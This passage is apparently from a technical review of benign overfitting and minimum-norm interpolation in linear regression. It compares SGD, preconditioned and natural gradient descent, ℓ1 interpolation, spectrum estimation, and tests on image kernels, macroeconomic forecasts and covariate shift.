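To fit n^(1/b) directions, a method must lower its effective ridge to the variance of the last one, n^(−α/b). One pass of SGD cannot lower it below about 1/n, so SGD falls short of the optimal rate if b < α, when too much of the signal lies in directions of small variance. Ridge regression falls short if b > 1 + 2α because its shrinkage of the strongest directions is only polynomial. For α = 2 and b = 1.5, the optimal rate is n^(−1/3) and SGD achieves n^(−1/4).

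These are worst-case rates over classes of problems, and the constants they omit can determine the result of the comparison at a realistic sample size, as they did in the hard case.

### Reusing samples

When b < α, more passes remove the limit on SGD. Lin and colleagues show that about n^(α/b − 1) passes are enough to reach the optimal rate. With α = 2, b = 1.5 and a million samples, that is on the order of 100 passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) measures the benefit of repetition by the *effective reuse rate*, how many times larger a data set would have to be for one pass to match K passes, with the step size tuned in both cases. The rates of Lin and colleagues imply that this is about K, up to constants, until K reaches n^(α/b − 1). This threshold grows with n, so a larger data set can usefully be repeated more times.

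Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, find that the randomness of SGD does not regularise the fit in linear regression when samples are drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed training set. In the limit of many samples and dimensions, they find that the test error equals that of gradient descent with very small steps on the same data, plus a term that is never negative. The noise in the updates has mean zero, so the average path of SGD is the gradient descent path. Because squared error is convex, scatter around that path can only raise the expected error.

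The harm is often small because the scatter is proportional to the training error. The scatter disappears as the model interpolates, and SGD ends with the test error of the minimum-norm fit. If some training error remains, a constant step leaves an extra error proportional to the step size. *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves the same decomposition at any finite size and any number of steps when the model can interpolate. SGD also needs less computation than gradient descent. For variances falling as 1/i², it takes about √n times as many steps to reach the same order of excess risk, but each step uses one sample instead of n, so the total work is lower by a factor of about √n.

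These results are consistent with the hard case, where single-pass SGD beats gradient descent, because SGD's average path depends on how it draws samples. When it draws with replacement from the training set, the average path is gradient descent on the *training* error, including the shrinkage from the tail. When every sample is new, the average path is gradient descent on the *test* error. That path has no such shrinkage, and no method can compute it from n samples. Scatter raises the error in both settings, but in the hard case single-pass SGD scatters around a much better path.

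Even n draws with replacement differ from one pass. They cover only about 63% of the samples, and the repeats are harmful here. When a sample is drawn again, the tail has already stored part of its label, based on an older, smaller head coefficient, and the update pulls the head back towards that older value. In the hard case at n = 10,000, one pass leaves an excess risk of 0.007, while n steps of size 1 with replacement on the same samples leave at least 0.09, because gradient descent with the same steps leaves that much.

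SGD that makes complete passes through the data might combine the advantages of single-pass SGD and gradient descent. It is identical to single-pass SGD if stopped after one pass, and it approaches gradient descent with very small steps and many passes. With good tuning, it is therefore at least about as good as either. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it can match the better of the two on every problem, and whether there is a still better way to reuse samples.

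## Can another optimiser or norm handle the tail better?

When p > n, gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolating fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. This norm penalises coefficients equally in every direction, but a unit of coefficient in a high-variance direction explains more of the labels, so the fit relies more on those directions. A different optimiser or norm can select another fit that matches the training labels equally well but relies on the directions in different proportions.

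### Rescaling the gradient

*Preconditioned* gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix P:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac\eta n\,P\,X^T(y-X\theta_t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta_\infty=PX^T(XPX^T)^{-1}y .$$

Gradient descent with preconditioner $P$, started from zero, converges to the interpolating vector with the smallest $\theta^TP^{-1}\theta$. It is equivalent to plain gradient descent on the rescaled inputs $P^{1/2}x$. If $P$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\pi_i$, the variance along $v_i$ changes from $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_i\pi_i$, but the signal energy $\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}$ stays the same. The general formula for test error therefore still applies, with $L_i=\lambda_i\pi_i/(\lambda_i\pi_i+\kappa)$. The learnabilities $L_i$ still sum to $n$, so preconditioning can redistribute learnability among the eigendirections but can't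 increase the total.

In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) study the preconditioner P = Σ⁻¹, which gives *natural gradient descent* in linear regression. It rescales every direction to variance 1, so all population directions train at the same speed and have learnability n/p. The prediction variance is then σ²/(γ − 1), where γ = p/n. They prove that no preconditioner in a broad class has a lower prediction variance, because the noise multiplier M is smallest when the learnability budget is spread evenly over all p directions.

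With tail A, natural gradient descent lowers the variance from 0.098σ² to 0.010σ², but the fit loses 99% of the leading signal energy instead of 1.1%. With tail B, M falls only from 11.1 to 11.0.

In fact, no interpolator can do well with tail B. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, derive the lowest excess risk that any interpolator can have, even one chosen with knowledge of θ*. The coefficient error Δ of an interpolator must satisfy XΔ = ε. Writing $X=Z\Sigma^{1/2}$ turns this into $Z(\Sigma^{1/2}\Delta)=\varepsilon$, and the excess risk is the squared length of $\Sigma^{1/2}\Delta$. The shortest solution gives

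$$\text{excess risk}\;\ge\;\varepsilon^T(ZZ^T)^{-1}\varepsilon .$$

For Gaussian inputs, the right-hand side averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), whatever the spectrum. This is about 11σ² with tail B and 0.010σ² with tail A.

### When rescaling helps

A spectrum with two equal groups shows the trade-off. Let p = 2n, with n directions of variance 1 and n of variance ρ < 1. Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, give closed formulas for this case, in which plain gradient descent has κ = √ρ. (Their variance formula gives Mσ², which also counts the noise in the new label.) For ρ = 0.01, the contributions to the excess risk are:

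| Source of error | Plain gradient descent | P = Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 5.05σ² | σ² |
| Each unit of signal energy in the high-variance group | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Each unit of signal energy in the low-variance group | 5 | 0.5 |

Plain gradient descent has high variance because the high-variance group contains exactly n directions, which puts that group at the interpolation threshold. As ρ falls to zero, the variance of plain gradient descent grows without limit, while that of natural gradient descent stays at σ². But natural gradient descent can also be arbitrarily worse than plain gradient descent. If the larger feature variance grows while the smaller one and the length of θ* stay fixed, the error of natural gradient descent grows in proportion to the larger variance, while the error of plain gradient descent grows only in proportion to its square root.

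If all the signal lies in the high-variance group, plain gradient descent is better when the signal energy exceeds 9σ². If it lies in the low-variance group, natural gradient descent is better at every noise level.

For a general spectrum, Amari and colleagues show that the bias is lowest when P matches the average squared coefficients. Plain gradient descent therefore has the lowest bias when the coefficients have no preferred direction, and natural gradient descent does when the squared coefficients are proportional to 1/λ_i. The P that gives the lowest bias, like the sign of the best ridge penalty, depends on how the coefficients align with the eigenvalues. Signal in omitted features, like label noise, favours natural gradient descent.

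A compromise between the two methods can have lower excess risk than either. When the signal energy in the high-variance group is 9σ², both methods have an excess risk of 5.5σ², while the general formula gives 3.2σ² for the compromise P = Σ^(−1/2). Plain ridge regression with the best penalty does better still, at about 2.5σ², but it doesn't interpolate.

Early stopping can favour plain gradient descent even if natural gradient descent has the lower final error, because the variance rises throughout training for every preconditioner P. In kernel regression, Amari and colleagues prove that a mixture of the two methods can reach the optimal error rate in about log n steps, whereas plain gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n.

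They also trained two-layer networks to imitate a teacher network on image data. As they added label noise, the error of plain gradient descent rose faster than that of natural gradient descent, and at some noise levels a mixture of the two did better than either. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the task when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. The best exponent for the preconditioner emphasises variance components that carry stable features and suppresses those that carry spurious ones.

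### The best interpolator for a given spectrum

Minimising the general formula over all learnabilities that sum to n gives the best preconditioner with the same eigenvectors as Σ:

$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\theta_i^{*2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(p-n)\,\lambda_i}.$$

The first term reduces the bias and the second reduces the variance. If the coefficients have no preferred direction and ‖θ*‖ = r, replacing each squared coefficient by its average, r²/p, gives

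$$P=I+\frac{\sigma^2}{r^2(1-n/p)}\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

a mixture of plain and natural gradient descent that moves towards the latter as the noise grows.

Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, search a much larger class of methods and reach the same answer. They consider every interpolator that minimises a sum of convex functions, one for each coefficient, where each function may depend on the eigenvalue of the corresponding direction. For Gaussian inputs, they derive a lower bound on the test error in terms of the spectrum, the noise and the distribution of the true coefficients. If the coefficients are also Gaussian, the norm corresponding to this P attains the bound.

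One of their examples has 30% of directions with variance 4 and 70% with variance 0.1. Taking p = n/0.3 and r = 1, the general formula gives these excess risks:

| Method | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| P = Σ⁻¹ | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Varma and Hassibi's optimal norm | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Best ridge penalty, no interpolation | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Predicting zero | 1.27 | 1.27 |

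At low noise, the minimum-norm fit is close to the best that an interpolator of this kind can do. At high noise, an interpolator that uses the spectrum does much better than the minimum-norm fit, but ridge regression does better than both without using the spectrum.

Oravkin and Rebeschini's results help explain why ridge has the lower error. They look for the best interpolator whose coefficients are linear in the labels, allowing it to depend on the training inputs, Σ, the signal-to-noise ratio and the covariance of the true coefficients. Their solution has two parts:

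$$\hat\theta=\hat\theta_{\text{ridge}}+\Sigma^{-1}X^T(X\Sigma^{-1}X^T)^{-1}\big(y-X\hat\theta_{\text{ridge}}\big).$$

When the coefficients have no preferred direction, the first part is ridge regression with its best penalty. The second part fits the residuals while changing predictions as little as possible. Natural gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts from the ridge fit instead of zero. For Gaussian coefficients and noise, the ridge fit is the posterior mean, so its error is independent of the labels. The second part therefore can't correct that error and only adds to the expected excess risk.

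### Sparse signals and the ℓ1 norm

If only a few coefficients are nonzero, minimising a different norm can recover a signal that minimising the Euclidean norm would lose. The usual choice is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

Muthukumar and colleagues explain the difference with Fourier features measured at n evenly spaced points. The features with frequencies k, k + n, k + 2n and so on take identical values at all n points, which makes them *aliases* of one another. With equal variances, the minimum-norm fit divides each pattern in the labels equally among its p/n aliases. This limits the harm from noise, which adds only σ²n/p to the excess risk. But it also shrinks a true coefficient to n/p of its value, and the rest "bleeds" into the other aliases, where it causes errors between the sample points.

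If the variances are unequal, the true feature keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + total variance of its aliases). This is the learnability formula, with the aliases' total variance as the effective ridge.

The minimum-ℓ1 fit uses at most n features instead of spreading the coefficients across all of them. It recovers a sufficiently sparse signal exactly from noiseless labels, but when the labels are noisy, it concentrates the noise in those few features. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that fitting the noise with at most n features adds at least a constant times σ²/ln(p/n) to the excess risk, even with the best choice of features.

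*Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) shows that, for Gaussian inputs of equal variance and a sparse signal, the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit has excess risk σ²/ln(p/n) to leading order. The risk therefore vanishes as p/n grows, though very slowly, provided p doesn't grow too fast. This disproved a conjecture that it could not vanish. In one of the paper's simulations, n = 400 and p = 20,000, for which the formula gives 0.26σ². Halving that at the same n would take a million features. At p = 20,000, noise adds only 0.02σ² to the risk of the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit, but that fit loses 98% of the signal energy. With a single nonzero coefficient, the ℓ1 fit is therefore better once the signal energy exceeds about 0.24σ².

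A norm between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ can do better than either. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, minimise $\sum_i|\theta_i|^\nu$ with 1 < ν < 2, for equal-variance inputs and one nonzero coefficient. If p grows as n² and ν = 1.1, the excess risk falls roughly as n^(−0.7). As ν approaches 1, the exponent approaches −1, which is the best any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants in the upper bound also grow exponentially in this limit, so the bound may be too loose to be useful at moderate n.

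Varma and Hassibi find a similar trade-off at fixed p/n. With equal variances and 30% of the coefficients nonzero, the ℓ1 fit beats the minimum-norm fit at some values of p/n when σ = 0.3. When σ = 0.7, the ℓ1 fit does much worse, and the minimum-norm fit is close to optimal.

A direct way around the trade-off is to treat signal and noise separately. Muthukumar and colleagues first estimate a signal with k nonzero coefficients by a sparse method that does not interpolate, such as the lasso (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty), and then fit the residuals with the smallest Euclidean norm. With the best first-stage estimators, the excess risk is of order

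$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k\ln(p/k)}n+\frac np\Big),$$

which is the best possible order for an interpolator. The first term is the error of the sparse estimate, and the second is the cost of interpolating.

### Diagonal linear networks

Gradient descent can also favour sparse solutions without an explicit ℓ1 norm. A *diagonal linear network* of depth 2 writes each coefficient as $\theta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and trains u and v. Predictions are still linear in the inputs, but the speed of training now depends on the coefficients. If every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at √a, the product $u_iv_i$ stays equal to a under gradient descent with very small steps. Each coefficient then moves at a rate proportional to

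$$u_i^2+v_i^2=\sqrt{\theta_i^2+4a^2}.$$

This acts like a preconditioner that changes during training. If a is large, all coefficients move at nearly the same rate and the result is close to the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit. If a is small, coefficients that are already large grow fastest, and the result approaches the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, determine how fast the distance from the minimum-ℓ1 fit shrinks as a decreases. For networks of depth 3 or more, which use higher powers of u and v, the distance shrinks in proportion to a. For depth 2, it shrinks as $a^{1-\varrho}$, where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the training data. In their experiments with noisy labels, ϱ was very close to 1. With ϱ = 0.9, reducing a by a factor of 1000 only halves the distance. Matt and Stöger suggest that deeper networks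 may therefore generalise better, but with noisy labels the minimum-ℓ1 fit isn't always a good target.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, study how the size of these solutions changes with more data when all inputs have equal variance. They take the fit that minimises $\sum_i|\theta_i|^\nu$ and measure its norm $(\sum_i|\theta_i|^m)^{1/m}$ for 1 ≤ m ≤ ν. Once n is large enough, the norm levels off if m > 2(ν − 1) and keeps growing if m is smaller. Diagonal networks follow the same pattern in their experiments, with the initial scale a determining an effective ν. Whether the size of the coefficients appears to level off therefore depends on the norm, which is another reason not to judge a fit by that size.

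### What a practitioner would need to know

Most of these improvements depend on information that the training data do not directly provide:

| Method | Knowledge of Σ | Knowledge of the signal or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | None | None |
| Natural gradient descent | Σ | None |
| Preconditioner with the lowest bias | Eigenvectors | Average squared coefficient in each direction |
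| Oravkin and Rebeschini's interpolator | Σ | Signal-to-noise ratio and covariance of θ* |
| Varma and Hassibi's optimal norm | Σ | Noise variance and distribution of θ* |
| Minimum-ℓ1 fit, diagonal network with small a | None | A basis in which θ* is sparse |
| Muthukumar and colleagues' best possible interpolator | Σ | θ* itself and the training noise |

Replacing Σ with the sample covariance doesn't work. If $P=(X^TX/n+cI)^{-1}$ for some c > 0, then $PX^T=X^T(XX^T/n+cI)^{-1}$. Every update is still a combination of the training inputs, so training from zero ends at the ordinary minimum-norm fit.

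Unlabelled inputs can provide the missing information about Σ. Amari and colleagues used up to 100,000 of them in their network experiments, and the advantage of natural gradient descent faded as they used fewer. Oravkin and Rebeschini avoid needing extra data by estimating Σ with the graphical lasso, a method that favours covariance matrices with a sparse inverse, and choosing the signal-to-noise ratio by cross-validation. In their two-group examples, the resulting interpolator was almost as accurate as the one using the true values. But Σ is diagonal in those examples, which suits the graphical lasso unusually well, and Oravkin and Rebeschini give no guarantee for a general covariance matrix.

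## Do real data have these spectra, and do the predictions hold?

To use the formulas on real data, we need the eigenvalues of Σ. When there are more parameters than samples, estimates of these eigenvalues from the training inputs are badly distorted. However, we can check some of the formulas' predictions without knowing the spectrum.

### Why sample eigenvalues mislead

The tail A example has ten leading directions of variance 1 and 10,000 tail directions of variance 0.001. With n = 100, the sample covariance has ten eigenvalues averaging about 1.1, another 90 between about 0.08 and 0.12, and 9,910 that are exactly zero, so none is close to the true tail variance of 0.001.

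Taken literally, this spectrum has 100 directions for 100 samples, which is the interpolation threshold. The general formula then gives a learnability of 1 in every direction and an infinite noise multiplier M, whereas the true multiplier is 1.10. The same happens with any data set that has p > n.

The nonzero sample eigenvalues still carry information about the tail. Those of tail A lie in a narrow band because its thousands of directions average out, while those of tail B (100 directions of variance 0.1) spread from about 0 to 0.4. Ledoit and Wolf's QuEST method uses such differences to estimate the population eigenvalues, by inverting the Marčenko–Pastur equation that links them to the sample ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2026) compares QuEST with a Bayesian method. With 50 or more samples, QuEST had little bias but a large variance. With 30 samples,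 it overestimated the ten smallest eigenvalues by a factor of about 1.4. The raw sample eigenvalues were worse, since the ten smallest were all zero. The Bayesian estimates had the smallest error in every setting but one.

It is easier to estimate only the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. At δ = 0, the effective ridge κ is close to $1/\mathrm{tr}[(XX^T)^{-1}]$, and for λ_i = i^(−α) it falls as n^(−α). We can therefore compute this trace for several sample sizes, plot it on logarithmic axes and read α off the slope. Simon and colleagues, who take the method from Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, tested it on 2,000 synthetic samples with a true α of 1.1. It gave 1.13, while fitting a line to the sample eigenvalues gave 0.90. An infinite spectrum with an exponent of 0.90 would have infinite total variance.

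### What we can check without knowing Σ

Cross-validation estimates the test error directly, and for these fits it doesn't require any refitting. Let $G=XX^T+\delta I$. If we leave out sample j and predict its label from the others, the error is

$$\frac{(G^{-1}y)_j}{(G^{-1})_{jj}} .$$

This also works at δ = 0, where the ordinary training residuals are all zero and give no information about the test error. The average of the squared leave-one-out residuals estimates the test error of a fit to n − 1 samples.

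The training inputs also tell us how harmful fitted noise will be. Differentiating the equation for κ shows that M equals n times the rate at which κ grows with δ. At δ = 0, this gives

$$M\approx\frac{n\,\mathrm{tr}(G^{-2})}{(\mathrm{tr}\,G^{-1})^2},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues of $XX^T$ are equal and large if a few of them are close to zero. The estimate needs no labels, but it is erratic near the interpolation threshold, where it depends on one or two tiny eigenvalues.

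The effective ranks and the signal in each direction are harder to estimate, because they depend on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the population covariance. Cross-validation assumes that the samples are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution.

### Power laws in image data

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on four sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They used kernel regression with a *neural tangent kernel*. To construct one, we approximate a network f(x; w) near its starting weights $w_0$ by

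$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+(w-w_0)\cdot\nabla_wf(x;w_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at the starting weights. The kernel is the dot product of two inputs' features. Simon and colleagues used the kernel of an infinitely wide Myrtle-10, a convolutional network.

They measured α from the trace, as above. They assumed that the signal's energy in direction i falls as i^(−b). If the labels have no noise, the test error of the interpolating fit should then fall as n^(−(b−1)), so the slope of another logarithmic plot gives b. Both plots were close to straight lines on all four data sets, and the two exponents were similar. The straight error curves also suggest that the labels have very little noise, since noise would have added a floor of about ασ² to the test error.

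Simon and colleagues used these exponents to predict how the test error changes with the ridge penalty, and the predicted curves matched the measured ones closely. They fitted one constant per curve to make theory and experiment agree at zero training error, so this experiment tests the shape of the curve and not its height. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the errors themselves. That test used random nonlinear features and 256 training images, with the spectrum taken from a kernel matrix of 30,000 images.

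### When the best fit has to interpolate

On these data sets, the lowest test error came at almost zero training error, and regularising more made the predictions worse. The general formula shows when to expect this. Let u = δ/(nκ), so that the learnabilities sum to n(1 − u). The training error is then u² times the test error. Raising u from zero has two effects for a power-law spectrum:

- The missed signal grows by a factor of $(1-u)^{-(b-1)}$.
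- The noise multiplier falls from α to $\alpha/(1+(\alpha-1)u)$.

For small u, these are relative changes of (b − 1)u and (α − 1)u. Without label noise, interpolation is therefore best if b ≥ α. Label noise doesn't grow with u, so it dilutes the first effect. If τ is the noise variance divided by the test error that the interpolating fit would have without noise, the condition becomes

$$\tau\le\frac{b-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} .$$

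Simon and colleagues prove that, for α > 1, 1 < b < 2α + 1 and large n, the best training error is a vanishing fraction of the test error exactly when this holds. The case b > α is the aligned one, in which Wu and Xu found that a negative ridge penalty can be best. If the inequality is strict, a negative penalty would do even better.

For example, when α = 1.2 and b = 1.3, the condition allows τ up to 0.42. Without noise, a ridge fit whose training error is a quarter of its test error has a test error 12% above that of the interpolating fit. With enough noise that τ = 2, the best fit's training error rises to about 21% of its test error, but the interpolating fit's test error is still only about 3% higher than the best fit's. Adding label noise in the image experiments also moved the best fit away from interpolation.

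Under the condition above, a fit that stays well short of interpolation does worse than the best ridge fit by a margin that doesn't shrink as n grows. Simon and colleagues call this *obligatory* overfitting. Benign overfitting is a weaker property, in which interpolation does almost as well as the best ridge fit and a moderate penalty would also be fine.

This behaviour lasts only while τ stays small. With a fixed noise variance, the missed signal shrinks as n grows, so τ eventually becomes too large, though this can take a very long time. For b = 1.3, n must grow about 2,000-fold for τ to grow tenfold, so if the labels are clean, the behaviour could persist at any sample size that matters in practice.

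### Predicting the kernel's spectrum from the raw inputs

Computing a kernel's spectrum from data normally means building and diagonalising a large matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way around this for kernels that don't change when we rotate the inputs. If the raw inputs have variances $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ along their principal directions, the kernel's eigenvalues are approximately

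$$c_m\,\gamma_1^{m_1}\gamma_2^{m_2}\cdots,\qquad m=m_1+m_2+\dots,$$

where the constant $c_m$ depends on the kernel and on the typical length of an input. Each eigenvector corresponds to a polynomial of degree $m_i$ in the i-th direction. With variances of 0.5 and 0.1 in two directions, for example, the three quadratic features have variances of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01 times $c_2$. A few strong directions in the raw inputs therefore produce strong products of those directions, followed by a long tail of weaker products.

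Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases. They then use it, with a polynomial decomposition of the labels, to accurately predict test error on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. They stress that the approximation is an empirical claim and that how well it holds depends on the data set. It also doesn't cover the convolutional kernels used in the previous experiments, which depend on which pixels are neighbours.

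### Macroeconomic forecasting

Economic data seem well suited to benign overfitting. A few common factors drive much of the movement in hundreds of published series, and each series also has idiosyncratic variation. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, show that such a factor structure implies most of the conditions in the benign overfitting theorem. As in the latent space model, the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of series while the rest stay bounded. The remaining condition is that there are enough tail directions of similar variance. Carriero et al. rely on a result by Nakakita and Imaizumi that extends the theorem to inputs that are correlated over time, but with a larger variance bound.

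Real panels fall well short of the last condition, which requires n/R_k to be close to zero. For 122 monthly US series and 798 months, the lowest value Carriero and colleagues found was 44, after treating 25 directions as the head. The other 97 directions count as only about 18 because their variances are so unequal. Even a perfectly flat tail would have left the ratio above 6. Their lowest value for quarterly data was 39. (Some of their quarterly estimates of R_k are below 1, which is impossible for non-negative eigenvalues, so those entries can't be right.)

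Carriero and colleagues added synthetic copies of the data to get past the interpolation threshold. Each copy keeps the estimated common factors and replaces the idiosyncratic part with fresh random noise. They forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment, training on the first 399 months and testing on the rest. In all four cases, the error rose sharply near the threshold and then fell as they added copies, a second descent that comes from a tail the researchers built themselves.

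They also prove that, with infinitely many copies, the minimum-norm fit becomes ridge regression on the estimated factors, with a penalty equal to the total idiosyncratic variance. This resembles Kobak and colleagues' result for random predictors, and it means the fit can be computed without generating the copies. Carriero and colleagues used this limiting form for their main forecasting test, with the previous value of the target as an extra predictor. The benchmark was the standard Stock–Watson model, which fits the same factors by ordinary least squares. They re-estimated both models on a rolling window, and the forecasts covered about 56 years.

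| | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | about 120 | about 240 |
| Training window | 120 months | 40 quarters |
| Series forecast better than the benchmark, one period ahead | 92% | 96% |
| Average ratio of root-mean-square errors, one period ahead | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Share of these wins that are statistically significant | 34% | 9% |
| Series forecast better at the longest horizon | 99% (12 months) | 96% (8 quarters) |
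| Share of these wins that are statistically significant | 50% | 30% |

The gains are widespread but small. The benchmark did better more often within subperiods. In forecasts one quarter ahead, it did better for 13% of the series in 1969–1989 and 15% in 1989–2009, but only 5% after that.

Carriero and colleagues attribute the advantage to a kernel that pools information from periods with similar economic conditions. But their kernel is a dot product of factor values, so the forecast is still linear in the factors and differs from the benchmark mainly through shrinkage. Shrinkage would also explain why the gain is larger with quarterly data. The selection rule allows up to 20 factors, and least squares with 21 coefficients has a noise multiplier of about 2.1 with 40 samples, compared with 1.2 with 120 samples.

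The study doesn't include a rolling test of the unpenalised minimum-norm fit on the original series, so it is better evidence for ridge regression on factors than for interpolation. In theory, series whose signal lies mostly in the leading directions should have gained the most, but Carriero and colleagues found only a weak relationship. A series' persistence over time was a better predictor of its gain.

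### When the test inputs have a different covariance

Test inputs often differ from the training data. For example, the photographs may be blurrier. Suppose the true coefficients stay the same but the test inputs have covariance $\Sigma_t$. The fit and its coefficient errors Δ don't change, but the excess risk is now $\Delta^T\Sigma_t\Delta$, so $\Sigma_t$ determines how much each error matters.

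If $\Sigma_t$ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, with variance $\tilde\lambda_i$ along $v_i$, each direction's contribution changes by a factor of $\tilde\lambda_i/\lambda_i$. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove that, when the effective rank r_k is a large enough multiple of n, the variance is, up to constants,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\tilde\lambda_i}{\lambda_i}+\frac{n\sum_{i>k}\tilde\lambda_i\lambda_i}{S_k^2}\right).$$

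If the shift multiplies every leading variance by f and every tail variance by g, this becomes σ²(fk/n + gn/R_k). Shrinking both groups reduces the error, and enlarging both increases it. When one group grows and the other shrinks, the result depends on which group contributed more of the error before the shift. Mallinar and colleagues call the overparameterisation *severe* if the leading group contributed more and *mild* if the tail did, after allowing for the relative sizes of the two changes.

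The general formula gives the following variances for our two tails.

| Change in the test inputs | Tail A | Tail B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10σ² | 10.1σ² |
| Leading variances × 2, tail variances × 0.1 | 0.18σ² | 3.1σ² |
| Leading variances × 0.1, tail variances × 2 | 0.03σ² | 18.1σ² |

Each shift helps with one tail and hurts with the other, even though the total variance rises from 20 to 21 in all four cases. Mallinar and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations with n = 60 and ten leading directions. As p grew, shifts that had helped just past the interpolation threshold became harmful, and shifts that had hurt there became helpful. A very wide tail also makes the fit more robust, because the error from the tail vanishes as long as g grows more slowly than R_k/n.

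These statements apply only to fitted noise. Mallinar and colleagues found the bias negligible in their simulations, but any signal in the tail that the fit missed would also count g times as much.

They then tried real images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with some training labels flipped. Blurring the test images lowers their variances, and the minimum-norm fit classified blurred images more accurately than the originals. Adding pixel noise, which raises the tail variances, made it less accurate. Applying both filters lowered the leading variances and raised the tail variances. A model trained on 500 images still did better on the filtered images than on the originals, but one trained on 2,000 did worse. The theory predicts this, since the model is far more overparameterised with 500 samples. (The paper's main text swaps the labels "mild" and "severe" here, but the figure caption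 is correct.) The agreement is encouraging because the experiment breaks several assumptions of the theory: the filters change the eigenvectors, no linear model generated the labels, and the plots show classification error instead of squared error.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, remove the restriction on eigenvectors and allow any test covariance. The training tail still needs a high effective rank, but the test tail doesn't, and only the test tail's overall size matters in their bound. This makes sense for fitted noise, because the minimum-norm fit spreads it evenly over a flat training tail. A given amount of test variance in the tail then picks up the same noise on average, whether it lies along one direction or a thousand.

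Ridge regression can do badly if the test inputs vary a lot in the tail. Tang and colleagues give cases where its excess risk falls no faster than 1/√n, while principal component regression achieves 1/n as long as the signal lies mainly in the leading directions. The noise that the minimum-norm fit puts in the tail can do little harm when the test inputs resemble the training inputs, but with tail A, a hundredfold increase in the tail variances at test time adds about 0.9σ² to the error. Least squares on the ten leading directions, if we know them, has a variance of 0.11σ² and puts no noise in the tail.

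*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) considers additional training data from related distributions. In one case, the source distribution's eigenvalues are all larger than the target's by the same factor a > 1, and the leading eigenvectors match. If all the eigenvectors match, such data reduce the variance on the target by a factor of a, because multiplying the training inputs by √a leaves the recovered signal unchanged and divides the fitted noise coefficients by √a.

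### How far this carries over to trained neural networks

The kernel experiments describe networks whose features stay fixed. With suitable scaling, the features become exactly fixed as the width goes to infinity, because each weight moves too little during training to change the gradients. The spectrum then depends only on the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs, and the linear theory applies if the features satisfy its usual assumptions.

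Networks of ordinary width can change their features a great deal, but some qualitative predictions still hold. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks under conditions where the features change, and found that the networks learned polynomials of CIFAR-5m images in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predict. Learning in this order doesn't imply that the kernel formula gives the right test error.

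Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks almost to interpolation on 200 Gaussian samples. With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks responded to distribution shifts as the linear theory predicts. With 20 dimensions, they did worse on both kinds of shifted data than on the original distribution, though the shift that was predicted to help hurt less than the one predicted to harm. Widening the networks from 512 to 2,048 units made no qualitative difference. Image-recognition networks (ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10 behaved like the low-dimensional networks. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, but most practical networks have far more parameters than samples and fewer input dimensions than samples. Having many parameters may therefore not be enough for a result about p > n to apply to them.

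Once training changes the features, the spectrum depends on the labels, including their noise, and the derivation of the formulas no longer holds. For example, suppose the signal lies in a single direction of tail A, where the learnability is 0.009. If training raised the variance in that direction alone to 1, the learnability would rise to about 0.9, and a prediction based on the initial spectrum would be far too pessimistic.

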